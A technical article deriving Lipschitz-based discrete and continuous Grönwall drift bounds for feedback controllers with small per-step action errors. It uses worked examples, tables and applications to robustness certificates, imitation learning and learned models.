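# Lipschitz and Grönwall bounds on how far small action errors can drive a trajectory

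## The control loop, the action error and the Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz and Grönwall bounds are inequalities that limit how far apart two trajectories of a system can move when both start from the same point and one has a small error at every step. Grönwall's inequality applies to systems that follow a differential equation, and a discrete version applies to systems that advance in steps. In both cases, the limit on how fast the gap can grow depends on a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs.

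Neural network controllers have given these old inequalities a new use, which is to bound how far a whole episode can stray when each action is slightly wrong. Verification tools can prove that such a controller changes its action only slightly when something disturbs its observation, but the proof covers only one decision. A robot makes hundreds of decisions in an episode, and every slightly wrong action leaves it in a slightly wrong state, from which it has to act again. *DRAP* (2026), a paper on continual learning for robots, notes that deviations can compound over a run until the task fails, even while the error at each step stays small. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) call this the compounding error problem in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*.

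### The loop and its two trajectories

The state x_t is the list of numbers that describes the system at step t. For a walking robot, it might include joint angles, speeds and the tilt of the body. The action u_t is what the controller applies at that step, such as a set of motor torques. The dynamics f give the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), and the policy π maps each state to an action, u_t = π(x_t). When f and π are both deterministic, the starting state determines every later state and action.

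Substituting the policy π into the dynamics f gives the closed-loop map F(x) = f(x, π(x)), which depends only on the current state and returns the next one. An episode is F applied H times, where the horizon H is the number of steps over which we compare two trajectories.

The clean trajectory x_0, x_1, …, x_H is the one on which every action is exactly what the policy prescribes. The perturbed trajectory starts from the same x_0, but its action is off by some amount d_t at each step:

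x̃_{t+1} = f(x̃_t, π(x̃_t) + d_t).

The action deviation ε is the largest size that d_t reaches at any step. The error d_t is the difference between two actions in the same state, the one the perturbed system has reached. The state drift e_t is the distance between x̃_t and x_t, so e_0 = 0. From the second step on, the actions along the two trajectories also differ because the policy is acting from different states. That part of the difference does not count towards ε, because the closed-loop map already contains it.

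The same comparison works in continuous time. For example, in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) start a learned policy and an expert policy from the same state and define the policy error as the difference between their actions.

The running example is a system with a single state variable and dynamics x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t. Without control (u_t = 0), any distance from zero grows by a fifth at every step. The policy u = −0.7x pushes back in proportion to the state. The closed-loop map is then F(x) = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, so the distance from zero halves at every step.

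### Lipschitz constants

A function g is Lipschitz if some number K satisfies |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K|x − y| for every pair of inputs x and y. The smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. For g(x) = 3x + 1, the constant is 3. The inputs 2 and 2.1, for example, give 7 and 7.3, so a gap of 0.1 becomes a gap of 0.3.

Not every function has a Lipschitz constant. The squares of 10 and 10.1 are about 20 times as far apart as the numbers themselves, the squares of 1,000 and 1,000.1 are about 2,000 times as far apart, and the factor grows without bound. But on the interval from −1 to 1, squaring has the constant 2. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) accordingly distinguish a policy's local constant, the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between a given state and others within a fixed distance of it, from a global constant that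 holds for all pairs of states. The global constant is never smaller than the local one, but they use it because computing the local constant at every state is intractable.

The closed-loop Lipschitz constant L is the Lipschitz constant of F, the largest factor by which one step of the loop can stretch the distance between two states. In the running example, L is 0.5 with the policy and 1.2 without it. *SegDiff* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, uses the same name for the constant in its error recursion, which it builds from Lipschitz assumptions on the dynamics and the expert policy.

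The action gain b is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the action alone, so it bounds how far a unit change in action can move the next state. In the running example b = 1, since u_t enters the dynamics with coefficient 1. An action error of size ε displaces the next state by at most bε, and each later step multiplies that displacement by at most L. The drift bound bε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1) levels off as H grows when L is below 1 and grows exponentially with H when L is above 1.

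All of these constants depend on the norm, which is the rule for measuring distance. For example, suppose the map is (p, q) → (0.5p + q, 0.5q) and the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm). The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) start 1 apart and land 1.5 apart. No pair is stretched by a larger factor, so the constant is 1.5. With straight-line distance it is about 1.21. If q is recorded in units a tenth the size, its values become ten times as large, and the constant in the maximum norm falls to 0.6. The change of units moves L from well above 1 to well below 1, although the physical system is the same.

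A Lipschitz constant without its norm is therefore half a statement, and L, b and ε have to use matching norms. Converting between norms also costs something. Wu and colleagues bound the change of an action in the maximum norm and then multiply by m, the number of action coordinates, to get a bound in straight-line distance. (The square root of m would have been enough.)

### What a per-step certificate proves

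A per-step certificate is a proof that, at a given state, no allowed change in the observation moves the action by more than a stated amount. Usually, a change is allowed if it shifts each sensor reading by at most some fixed radius. In the running example, if the reading is off by an error δ of size at most 0.1, then the action −0.7(x + δ) differs from −0.7x by at most 0.07 for every x.

Neural networks need a more elaborate method. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) starts with the set of all observations within the allowed radius and passes it through the network layer by layer. The method represents each set as a zonotope, which contains every point reached by adding bounded multiples of a few fixed vectors to a centre. Only linear layers map zonotopes exactly to zonotopes. Computing the exact output set is NP-hard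 for networks built from the common function max(0, z), so the method computes a larger set that is sure to contain it. The width of the final set limits how far the action can move, and training penalises that width. The resulting policies pass formal verification under input perturbations up to nine times as large as those that ordinarily trained policies withstand.

Some certificates cover the action at each state, and others cover cumulative reward. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review both kinds in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, and their own method certifies reward. A reward certificate covers a whole episode, but it gives only a lower bound on the reward and does not limit where the state can go. Wu and colleagues also move from the action to a guarantee on value, in their case for a discounted objective, in which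 later rewards count for less.

In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present an action certificate for a policy that works from camera images. Cameras on robots shift because of loose mounts or heat, so the certificate addresses how far the commanded action can move if the camera turns by up to 1° about each axis and shifts by up to 1 mm along each. The main test is a simulated task in which a robot arm puts a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and closes the drawer.

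For each of 200 starting situations, the researchers draw one random camera pose, run the policy on the original and shifted views in sixteen stored states, and record the largest difference in any movement coordinate as the score. The radius is the second-largest of the 200 scores. Split conformal prediction then guarantees a probability of at least 99% that the score for a new start with a new random pose is within the radius. Across three training runs, the median radius was 0.111 for policies trained to keep the propagated set narrow, compared with 0.191 after ordinary fine-tuning.

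This guarantee is weaker than a strict per-step certificate in that it holds for randomly drawn poses, with a 1% allowance, and not for every pose in the permitted range. Huang and colleagues also compute a strict enclosure for a set of inputs deeper in the network, but it is loose, with a width typically 16 times the largest deviation an attack could find inside the same set. For the three comparison methods, the ratio is more than 500.

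More important for a whole episode, the robot and the scene stay fixed while the camera moves. Each score compares two outputs for one frozen scene from a clean run, and the robot never carries out the shifted action and then observes the scene again. Huang and colleagues also run their policies in closed loop and require a success rate of at least 85% with and without the camera shift, but that experiment is not part of the guarantee. A camera that has slipped on its mount stays out of position, so there is little reason to expect the errors it causes to cancel from one step to the next.

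A tight certificate also doesn't imply that the clean trajectory is good. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) trained a controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and 6 actions, and penalised the width of its action intervals during training. An observation error of up to 0.05 in standardised units gives an action interval with a half-width of 0.0455, on a scale from −1 to 1. The robot still fell 8 times in 50 runs of 1,000 steps, with no randomness in the policy or the dynamics.

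### From a wrong observation to a wrong action

A sensor error changes what the policy receives and leaves the true state alone. Li and colleagues build their model this way: the agent acts on s_t + δ_t, and the system moves on from s_t. In the notation of the control loop, the next state is f(x̃_t, π(x̃_t + δ_t)). Adding and subtracting π(x̃_t) gives f(x̃_t, π(x̃_t) + d_t), with

d_t = π(x̃_t + δ_t) − π(x̃_t).

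A per-step certificate bounds this quantity, so the certified amount can serve as ε at any state where the certificate holds. Many certification papers, including the one by Wendl and colleagues, instead use ε for the size of the observation error. In the running example, an observation error of 0.1 gives an action deviation of 0.07.

The same d_t can represent an imitator's error, which *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) writes as a perturbation added to the expert's action. It can also represent the rounding error of an actuator with only a few settings, or the difference between a controller that needs a lot of computation and an approximation that needs less.

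Suppose the sensor in the running example always reads 0.1 too high. The policy then pushes 0.07 too far in the negative direction at every step. Starting from 1, the two trajectories are as follows.

| Step | Clean state | Perturbed state | State drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.145 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.0688 | 0.1313 |
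| 5 | 0.0313 | −0.1044 | 0.1356 |

Each step halves the existing drift and adds 0.07, so the drift rises towards 0.14 but never exceeds it. If the policy is switched off and a faulty actuator adds 0.07 at every step, the action deviation is the same as before, but the drift reaches 0.52 after five steps, 13 after twenty and more than 3,000 after fifty.

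## Deriving the drift bound

One inequality limits how much the drift can grow in a single step, and applying it H times gives the drift bound. The inequality also explains why the drift in the running example levelled off with the policy on and grew without limit with it off.

### One step

After step t, the clean system moves on to F(x_t) and the perturbed system to f(x̃_t, π(x̃_t) + d_t). The derivation compares both with a third point, F(x̃_t), which is where the perturbed system would have gone if its action at this step had been exactly right. Subtracting that point and adding it back leaves the difference unchanged:

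x̃_{t+1} − x_{t+1} = [f(x̃_t, π(x̃_t) + d_t) − F(x̃_t)] + [F(x̃_t) − F(x_t)].

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so each bracket can have its own limit. The bracket with d_t compares two actions taken in the same state. The actions differ by at most ε, so the resulting states differ by at most bε. The other bracket compares the closed-loop map at two states a distance e_t apart, and L limits the result to L·e_t. Together they give

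e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + bε.

The table in the running example uses this rule with L = 0.5 and bε = 0.07. In this argument the policy acts at x̃_t, so the error bound ε has to hold at the states the perturbed system visits.

The same inequality can include other errors, such as the small numerical error a simulator introduces at every step. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, split the one-step error into a numerical part, a part proportional to the existing state error and a part proportional to the mismatch in action. The numerical part is a constant added to bε.

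### From one step to H steps

Since e_0 = 0, applying the inequality repeatedly gives e_1 ≤ bε, then e_2 ≤ Lbε + bε, then e_3 ≤ L²bε + Lbε + bε. After H steps,

e_H ≤ bε(1 + L + L² + … + L^{H−1}).

Each term in the sum comes from one action error. The error at the final step has no later steps in which to grow, so it contributes bε. The error at the first step passes through H − 1 further steps and contributes up to L^{H−1}bε.

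To get the closed form, call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying it by L gives L + L² + … + L^H, which has the same terms as S except that it has gained L^H and lost 1. So LS − S = L^H − 1, and dividing by L − 1 gives the drift bound:

e_H ≤ bε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

When L = 1 the division is impossible, but the sum is then just H ones, and the bound is bεH.

If the two trajectories start a distance e_0 apart, each of the H steps multiplies that gap by at most L, which adds L^H·e_0 to the bound. *Local Stable Manifold for the Bidirectional Discrete-Time Dynamics* includes this general form of the inequality as a lemma for proving that certain systems have a stable manifold, a set of starting points from which the system settles towards an equilibrium.

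For L above 1, the terms can be regrouped as

e_H ≤ L^H[e_0 + bε/(L − 1)] − bε/(L − 1).

Over a long run, a small action error at every step therefore has nearly the same effect on the bound as starting bε/(L − 1) away from the right state. With L = 1.1 and bε = 0.01, that distance is 0.1.

### How the bound grows

The factor (L^H − 1)/(L − 1) shows how many times larger than bε the drift can become.

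| L | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 64 | 170 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | 137,796 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

When L is below 1, the map is a contraction, so it brings every pair of states closer together. L^H shrinks towards zero as H grows, and the drift never exceeds bε/(1 − L), however long the episode. A starting gap e_0 does not change this bound in the long run, because its contribution, L^H·e_0, also shrinks towards zero.

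The ceiling can be high, though, and the bound can take many steps to approach it. With L = 0.9, the ceiling is 10bε, and the bound reaches 90% of it after 22 steps. With L = 0.99, the ceiling is 100bε, and reaching 90% takes 230 steps. For a controller with L = 0.99 in a 50-step episode, the bound is 39.5bε, which is closer to the 50bε of the linear case than to the ceiling.

At L = 1 the loop neither stretches nor shrinks the drift in the worst case, so the errors add up. The exponential growth for L > 1 can be hard to see over short horizons, since the factors for L = 1 and L = 1.01 are almost equal after ten steps.

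L also determines which action errors contribute most to the bound, because each error's contribution is multiplied by L at every later step. In an expanding loop with L = 1.1 and H = 50, the first ten errors account for 62% of the bound. In a contracting loop with L = 0.9 and the same H, the last ten account for 65%.

### A system that attains the bound

A one-dimensional system is enough to show that the bound can't be improved without further information. Take x_{t+1} = Lx_t + u_t, with a policy that always prescribes u_t = 0, and start at x_0 = 0. The clean trajectory stays at zero. Now let a faulty actuator add ε at every step. The perturbed state is ε after one step, Lε + ε after two and ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1) after H. Here b = 1, so the drift equals the bound at every horizon. (For any other action gain, replace u_t with b·u_t.)

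No smaller bound can be derived from L, b, ε and H alone, because this scalar system has those constants and drifts further than a smaller bound would allow. A smaller bound needs some other fact about the system, such as the direction in which it stretches or the pattern of the action errors.

Equality holds only if, at every step, the loop stretches the current drift by the full factor L, and the new displacement has the full size bε and points the same way as the stretched drift. The running example meets both conditions because its drift can grow in only one direction and its sensor always errs to the same side. Most systems fail at least one, so the bound is usually loose.

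Amster and Epstein (2023), in *An abstract Gronwall inequality on a Banach lattice*, make the same point about optimality for a much wider class of inequalities. Replacing ≤ with = gives an equation whose solution also satisfies the original inequality, so no valid bound can lie below that solution. The scalar system is still needed for control because it shows that a closed loop can produce the sequence e_{t+1} = L·e_t + bε.

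### Constants that change from step to step

A single L has to cover the worst step of the whole episode. If a different constant L_t is available for each step, along with its own action gain b_t and action deviation ε_t, the derivation goes through unchanged and products take the place of powers:

e_H ≤ e_0·(L_0·L_1·…·L_{H−1}) + Σ b_k ε_k·(L_{k+1}·…·L_{H−1}),

where the sum runs over the steps k from 0 to H − 1 and the product in the last term is 1 when k = H − 1. Each action error gets multiplied only by the constants of the steps that come after it.

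The difference can be enormous for a loop that alternates between constants of 2 and 0.4, as a robot might if it were unstable while its foot was in the air and stable once the foot landed. Every two steps multiply the old drift by 0.8, so the bound never exceeds 15bε, however long the robot walks. Using the larger constant for every step gives a bound of 1.1 × 10^15 bε after fifty steps.

Some published versions of the inequality do not cover this case. Amster and Epstein start from the condition x_i ≤ A_i + ΣB_j x_j, where the sum runs over the earlier steps. They require every B_j to be nonnegative, so the growth factor for a step, 1 + B_j, is never below 1. The discrete lemma in *Asymptotic stability of controlled differential equations. Part I* (2019) has the same restriction. Applying either result to the alternating loop requires rounding the 0.4 up to 1, which gives a bound that doubles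 every two steps.

The version for a recursion u(n+1) ≤ c_n·u(n) + b_n avoids the problem because c_n can be less than 1. *Discrete Grönwall inequality*, a documentation page for the mathematical library of the proof checker Lean, gives this product form as a general theorem that holds even in number systems without subtraction.

### Drift added up over an episode

Sometimes the total drift matters more than the drift at the end. If a reward can change by at most K for each unit of distance between states, then state drift can change the total reward over H steps by at most K times the summed drift. Adding the drift bounds for steps 0 to H − 1 gives

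e_0 + e_1 + … + e_{H−1} ≤ bε[(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)² − H/(L − 1)],

with e_0 = 0. For L = 1 the right-hand side becomes bεH(H − 1)/2.

At H = 50, this comes to about 401bε for L = 0.9, 1,225bε for L = 1 and 11,139bε for L = 1.1. A contracting loop (L < 1) still accumulates drift because a small constant offset at every step adds up, but in the long run the total grows only in proportion to H. At L = 1 it grows with the square of H. Above 1 the exponential term dominates, and most of the total comes from the last part of the episode.

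### The longest horizon within a safety margin

Suppose the clean trajectory always keeps a distance of more than m from any unsafe state, such as a collision or a fall. The perturbed trajectory is then safe for as long as its drift is at most m. Setting the drift bound equal to m and solving for H gives the longest horizon for which safety is guaranteed. For L above 1, this is the largest whole number H with

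H ≤ ln(1 + m(L − 1)/(bε)) / ln L.

With L = 1.1, bε = 0.01 and m = 1, the expression inside the logarithm is 11 and the horizon is 25 steps. Halving ε raises the expression to 21 and the horizon to 31 steps. A certificate twice as tight, or an actuator twice as accurate, therefore adds only 6 steps.

The table gives the guaranteed horizon for m = 1 and other combinations of L and bε.

| L | bε = 0.01 | bε = 0.005 | bε = 0.001 |
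|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 25 | 31 | 48 |
| 1.05 | 36 | 49 | 80 |
| 1.01 | 69 | 110 | 240 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The gain is logarithmic because drift compounds. Halving ε halves the bound at every step, so the bound must double to return to its previous value. When drift grows by 10% a step, doubling takes about 7.3 steps (ln 2/ln 1.1), however small ε already is. Here the gain is slightly less, 6.8 steps before rounding, because new errors still contribute noticeably to the growth early in the episode.

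The requirement becomes much stricter over longer episodes. With L = 1.1, bε must be about 7 × 10^−6 for a horizon of 100 steps and about 4 × 10^−43 for 1,000 steps, the length of the HalfCheetah episodes. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 at about the sixteenth decimal place, so no certificate for a real controller could come close to meeting the 1,000-step requirement.

Lowering L has a much larger effect. With bε fixed at 0.01, lowering L from 1.1 to 1.05 adds 11 steps, and lowering it from 1.1 to 1 adds 75. At L = 0.99 the ceiling bε/(1 − L) is exactly 1, so the drift never leaves the margin. A designer who wants a guarantee for a long episode should therefore improve the loop's stability before the accuracy of each action, at least if L is the system's true constant and not an overestimate.

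These horizons are guarantees, not predictions of failure. At step 26 the bound passes 1, but the actual drift may still be tiny.

### Grönwall's inequality in continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, so their dynamics specify a velocity instead of a next state: dx/dt = g(x, u). The closed loop is G(x) = g(x, π(x)). Λ is now the Lipschitz constant of G, and b bounds how much a unit change in action can change the velocity. Both are rates per unit of time.

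The tool for this case is Grönwall's inequality, which Thomas Hakon Grönwall published in 1919 in a paper on how the solutions of differential equations change when a parameter changes. An action error also changes the equations that the system follows, so the control problem is similar to the one he studied.

Cho, Dragomir and Kim (2007), in *On some Gronwall type inequalities with iterated integrals*, restate the 1919 result. In the notation used here, if a continuous function u satisfies

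0 ≤ u(t) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ [a + Λu(s)] ds

for all times t up to T, then u(t) ≤ aTe^{ΛT}. The difficulty is that u appears on both sides: the condition limits u in terms of its own past. Grönwall's inequality turns this circular limit into an explicit one.

Richard Bellman proved a somewhat more general integral form in a 1943 paper on the stability of linear differential equations, and many authors now use both names for the result. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gronwall lemma* uses the name Bellman–Gronwall only for a version in which the term outside the integral may vary with time. It also gives the simplest form: if a nonnegative function φ satisfies dφ/dt ≤ Cφ, then φ(t) ≤ e^{Ct}φ(0).

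For the drift, the derivation follows the discrete one closely. Howard (2025), in *The Gronwall Inequality*, a note that began as a homework problem in 1998, compares the solutions of two different differential equations. Only one of the equations has to have a Lipschitz constant. Let that be the clean closed loop, and let δ(t) be the distance between the clean and perturbed states at time t. Adding and subtracting G(x̃) and using the triangle inequality gives

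dδ/dt ≤ Λδ + bε.

Moving Λδ to the left and multiplying both sides by e^{−Λt} turns the left-hand side into the derivative of a single product:

d/dt [e^{−Λt}δ(t)] ≤ bεe^{−Λt}.

Integrating from 0 to t, with δ(0) = 0, gives e^{−Λt}δ(t) ≤ (bε/Λ)(1 − e^{−Λt}). Multiplying by e^{Λt} then gives the continuous drift bound:

δ(t) ≤ (bε/Λ)(e^{Λt} − 1).

A starting gap of δ(0) adds e^{Λt}δ(0) to the bound. The distance can have a sharp corner when it reaches zero, and its derivative does not exist at such a corner. Howard shows that the derivative still exists at almost every time, which is enough for the integration.

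This bound is smaller than Grönwall's original from 1919, which with a = bε gives bεTe^{ΛT}, about five times as large at ΛT = 5. The original bound in effect takes all the action errors of the whole period, bεT in total, and lets them grow from time zero. The Bellman–Gronwall version accounts for the fact that an error made near the end has little time to grow.

In recent work on learned controllers, Cheng and colleagues use the result in much the same form. They train a policy to match both the expert's actions and the rate at which those actions change. They prove that the policy's error along the expert trajectory is at most its initial value plus the largest mismatch in the rate of change times the elapsed time. They then bound the state deviation by that policy error times (L_a/β)(e^{βt} − 1), where L_a corresponds to b and β to Λ. Better training reduces the policy error, but the exponential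 factor remains. Once the exponential dominates, halving the error adds only (ln 2)/β to the guaranteed time, by the same logarithmic rule as in discrete time.

In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of bound to patients whose condition changes continuously but whom doctors can assess only now and then. They use Grönwall's inequality to bound the state deviation over a time τ by b(e^{|λ|τ} − 1)/|λ| plus a term for random disturbances, where b and λ are constants specific to their model. Their method tightens the safety condition at each assessment so that meeting it keeps the patient safe until the next one, with high probability.

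### How sampling recovers the discrete bound

Suppose a continuous system is recorded every h seconds, so that step t of the discrete system is time th. Two clean trajectories can move apart by a factor of at most e^{Λh} during one interval, so L = e^{Λh} is a valid constant for the sampled loop. Action errors during the interval can add at most (bε/Λ)(e^{Λh} − 1), by the continuous bound, and this quantity takes the place of bε in the discrete bound. After H intervals, the result is

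(bε/Λ)(e^{Λh} − 1) · (e^{ΛhH} − 1)/(e^{Λh} − 1) = (bε/Λ)(e^{ΛhH} − 1).

Since hH is the elapsed time, this is exactly the continuous bound.

Many simulators instead use Euler's method, which moves the state in a straight line during each interval: x_{t+1} = x_t + h·g(x_t, u_t). The closed-loop constant is then at most 1 + Λh, the action gain is hb, and the drift bound becomes (bε/Λ)[(1 + Λh)^H − 1]. For Λ = 1 and a total time of 5, the factor multiplying bε/Λ is 147.4 in continuous time. With Euler's method it is 56.7 for 10 steps, 116.4 for 50 and 143.8 for 500, approaching the continuous value from below as the steps get shorter.

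Converting Λ into L gives a loose bound for stable systems because a Lipschitz constant can't be negative. The continuous bound therefore grows without limit even when the loop pulls every pair of states together. For example, the system dx/dt = −x + u, with a policy that prescribes u = 0, has Λ = 1 and b = 1. A constant action error of ε causes a drift of ε(1 − e^{−t}), which never reaches ε, but the continuous bound at t = 5 is about 147ε.

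Measuring L directly on the sampled system avoids the loss. Over an interval h, the map is x → e^{−h}x, so L = e^{−h} < 1. Each step adds a displacement of at most ε(1 − e^{−h}), and dividing this by 1 − L gives an upper bound of exactly ε. Another remedy is to stay in continuous time and replace Λ with the logarithmic norm, which measures the rate of separation and can be negative.

### The looser exponential version

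What most papers call the discrete Grönwall inequality has an exponential where the drift bound has L^H. The exponential comes from the inequality 1 + x ≤ e^x, which holds for every x. Setting x = L − 1 gives L ≤ e^{L−1}, and therefore L^H ≤ e^{(L−1)H}. The proof in *A regularization method for the parameter estimation problem in ordinary differential equations* (2018) makes this replacement at every step. *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Lan, 2026) likewise replaces (1 + γh)^N with e^{γNh} in a lemma for recursions of this kind, where N is the number of steps and γ is a growth rate, not a discount factor.

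The exponential version is popular because it comes from numerical analysis, where a method makes a small error at each step and analysts want to know how large the total error becomes by a fixed time T. Dixon and McKee (1984) describe discrete Gronwall inequalities as a widely used tool for analysing finite difference equations, which approximate differential equations in steps, and cite Henrici's 1962 book as an introduction.

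A typical lemma appears in *Randomised one-step time integration methods for deterministic operator differential equations* (2021). If the error starts at zero and satisfies y_{k+1} ≤ (1 + Ah)y_k + Bh^p, it stays below (B/A)(e^{AT} − 1)h^{p−1}. The exponential depends only on the total time T, not on the number of steps. The bound has one fewer power of h than the error added at each step because the number of steps, T/h, grows as h shrinks. Replacing the numerical error term Bh^p with bε gives the recursion for state drift.

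With very short steps, 1 + Ah is so close to e^{Ah} that replacing it barely loosens the bound, but a controller's steps are not always that short. The table compares three valid bounds at H = 50, each as a multiple of bε.

| Bound | L = 1.1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (L^H − 1)/(L − 1) | 1,164 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| (e^{(L−1)H} − 1)/(L − 1) | 1,474 | 5.2 × 10^21 |
| H·e^{(L−1)H} | 7,421 | 2.6 × 10^23 |

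The bound in the last row is the discrete counterpart of Grönwall's 1919 result, since it also treats every error as growing from the beginning. In the example with a margin of 1 and bε = 0.01, the exponential version in the middle row guarantees 23 steps instead of 25 for L = 1.1, and 4 instead of 6 for L = 2.

For a contraction (L < 1), replacing L^H with the larger exponential makes the bound invalid. The closed form is then (1 − L^H)/(1 − L), so a larger number in place of L^H makes the result smaller. With L = 0.5 and H = 2, the correct factor is 1.5, but the exponential formula gives 1.26, which the running example exceeds at its second step. The published lemmas exclude this case by requiring the growth rate to be at least zero, so a stable controller needs the version with L^H.

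## On which states the action error must be bounded

The drift bound assumes that the action error stays within ε at the states the perturbed system visits, which can't be listed before the run. Engineers usually have a record of clean runs instead. Bounding the error at the recorded states also gives a drift bound, but that bound uses the Lipschitz constant of a different loop.

### Two ways to split the one-step gap

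Let π̂ be the policy that actually runs, for example an imitator's, and call p(x) = π̂(x) − π(x) the policy error at x. The perturbed trajectory then follows its own closed-loop map, F̂(x) = f(x, π̂(x)), with Lipschitz constant L̂. (If the error also changes with time, as a sensor error can, L̂ has to cover the map at every step.)

After one step the two systems are at F̂(x̃_t) and F(x_t). The derivation of the drift bound compared both with F(x̃_t), a clean step from the perturbed state. Comparing both with F̂(x_t), a perturbed step from the clean state, works just as well:

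F̂(x̃_t) − F(x_t) = [F̂(x̃_t) − F̂(x_t)] + [F̂(x_t) − F(x_t)].

Now the existing drift passes through the perturbed loop, and the two policies act at the clean state. The triangle inequality gives one result for each choice:

e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + b|p(x̃_t)|

e_{t+1} ≤ L̂·e_t + b|p(x_t)|

Both inequalities hold at every step, but neither justifies combining the clean loop's L with an error measured only on the clean trajectory. This mistake is easy to make because L often belongs to a well-understood controller and the data come from the clean trajectory. A bound that uses an error measured only there requires L̂, which may be much larger than L and, if π̂ is a neural network, may be unknown.

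Theories of imitation learning differ in the same way. According to *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023), earlier work either constrains the learned policy to be stable, which controls the perturbed loop, or assumes that the expert is stable, which controls the clean loop. Constraining the learned policy is hard in practice.

### The running example from x = 0

The clean policy u = −0.7x outputs zero at x = 0, so the clean system never moves if it starts there. If a second policy stays within 0.01 of the clean one at every state, then with L = 0.5 and b = 1 its drift never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02, however long the episode.

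A policy that outputs 0.01 in every state also has an error of exactly 0.01 on the clean trajectory, which contains only the state 0. But this policy does not correct deviations, so the closed loop is F̂(x) = 1.2x + 0.01.

| Step | Largest possible drift, error within 0.01 everywhere | Drift with constant output 0.01 | Policy error at the state reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
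| 10 | 0.020 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 1.87 | 1.32 |
| 30 | 0.020 | 11.8 | 8.28 |

The bound with L̂ = 1.2 and an error of 0.01 gives exactly the values in the third column. The error is 0.01 at all thirty steps of the clean run, so comparing the two policies at those states would not reveal a problem.

The system in this example is unstable without control, but an imitator's drift can grow exponentially even when the system is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues construct cases where this happens although the dynamics and the expert's closed loop both damp perturbations exponentially.

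### The same recursion for learned models

A learned model of a system raises the same problem. To predict many steps ahead, a planner feeds the model's predictions back into it, and the errors compound. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) bound the compounded error for systems with random transitions.

With random transitions the prediction is a probability distribution, so they compare predictions using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic predictions, it equals the ordinary distance between the predicted states. They justify this choice with an example in which the real system randomly adds or subtracts c₁ and the model randomly adds or subtracts c₂. The Wasserstein distance between the two is |c₁ − c₂|, while the Kullback–Leibler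 divergence, a more common measure, is infinite unless the constants are identical.

They call a model Δ-accurate if, for every state and every action, its distribution for the next state is within Δ of the true one. K_T is the Lipschitz constant of the true transitions. The model is a random choice among deterministic functions, and K_F is the largest Lipschitz constant among those functions. Their Theorem 1 starts the model and the system from the same distribution and applies the same fixed sequence of n actions to both. The distance between the resulting distributions is then at most

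Δ(1 + K̄ + K̄² + … + K̄^{n−1}), where K̄ = min(K_F, K_T).

This is the geometric sum of the drift bound, with Δ in place of bε. The minimum appears because the proof can use either of two intermediate terms. Applying the model to the true distribution after n − 1 steps gives the bound with K_F, and applying the true system to the model's distribution gives the bound with K_T. Both bounds hold, so the smaller one does too. The K_F proof requires the error bound at states the real system reaches, while the K_T proof requires it at states the model predicts. Assuming that Δ bounds the error at every state covers both.

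Because the actions follow a fixed sequence, K_T describes the system without feedback, and in the running example it would be 1.2 for any policy. To apply the theorem to a closed loop, one can build the policy into the transitions, which leaves a system with a single action. The smaller of the Lipschitz constants for the true loop 0.5x and the constant policy's loop 1.2x + 0.01 is then 0.5. But the theorem also needs a Δ that bounds the difference between the loops at every x, and no finite Δ does, because they differ by |0.7x + 0.01|. Using the error of 0.01 measured at x = 0 as Δ would give a limit of 0.02, and the actual drift after 30 steps is nearly 600 times that.

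Asadi and colleagues show that their bound is tight when T(s) = Ks and the model is Ks + Δ, and they extend it to errors in discounted value. They also trained policies inside neural network models with limited weights on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. An intermediate limit gave the best policies. A tighter limit lowers K_F but also makes the model less able to fit the data, which raises Δ.

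### When the policy error has a Lipschitz constant

An error bound on the clean trajectory becomes more useful if the policy error can change only gradually between nearby states. Let L_e be the Lipschitz constant of p, and let ε_c be the largest policy error on the clean trajectory. At the perturbed state, a distance e_t away, the error is at most ε_c + L_e·e_t. Putting this into the inequality with the clean loop's L gives

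e_{t+1} ≤ (L + b·L_e)e_t + bε_c.

The drift bound therefore holds with growth factor L + b·L_e. For the constant policy, p(x) = 0.01 + 0.7x, so L_e = 0.7 and the factor is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, which equals the Lipschitz constant of the perturbed loop.

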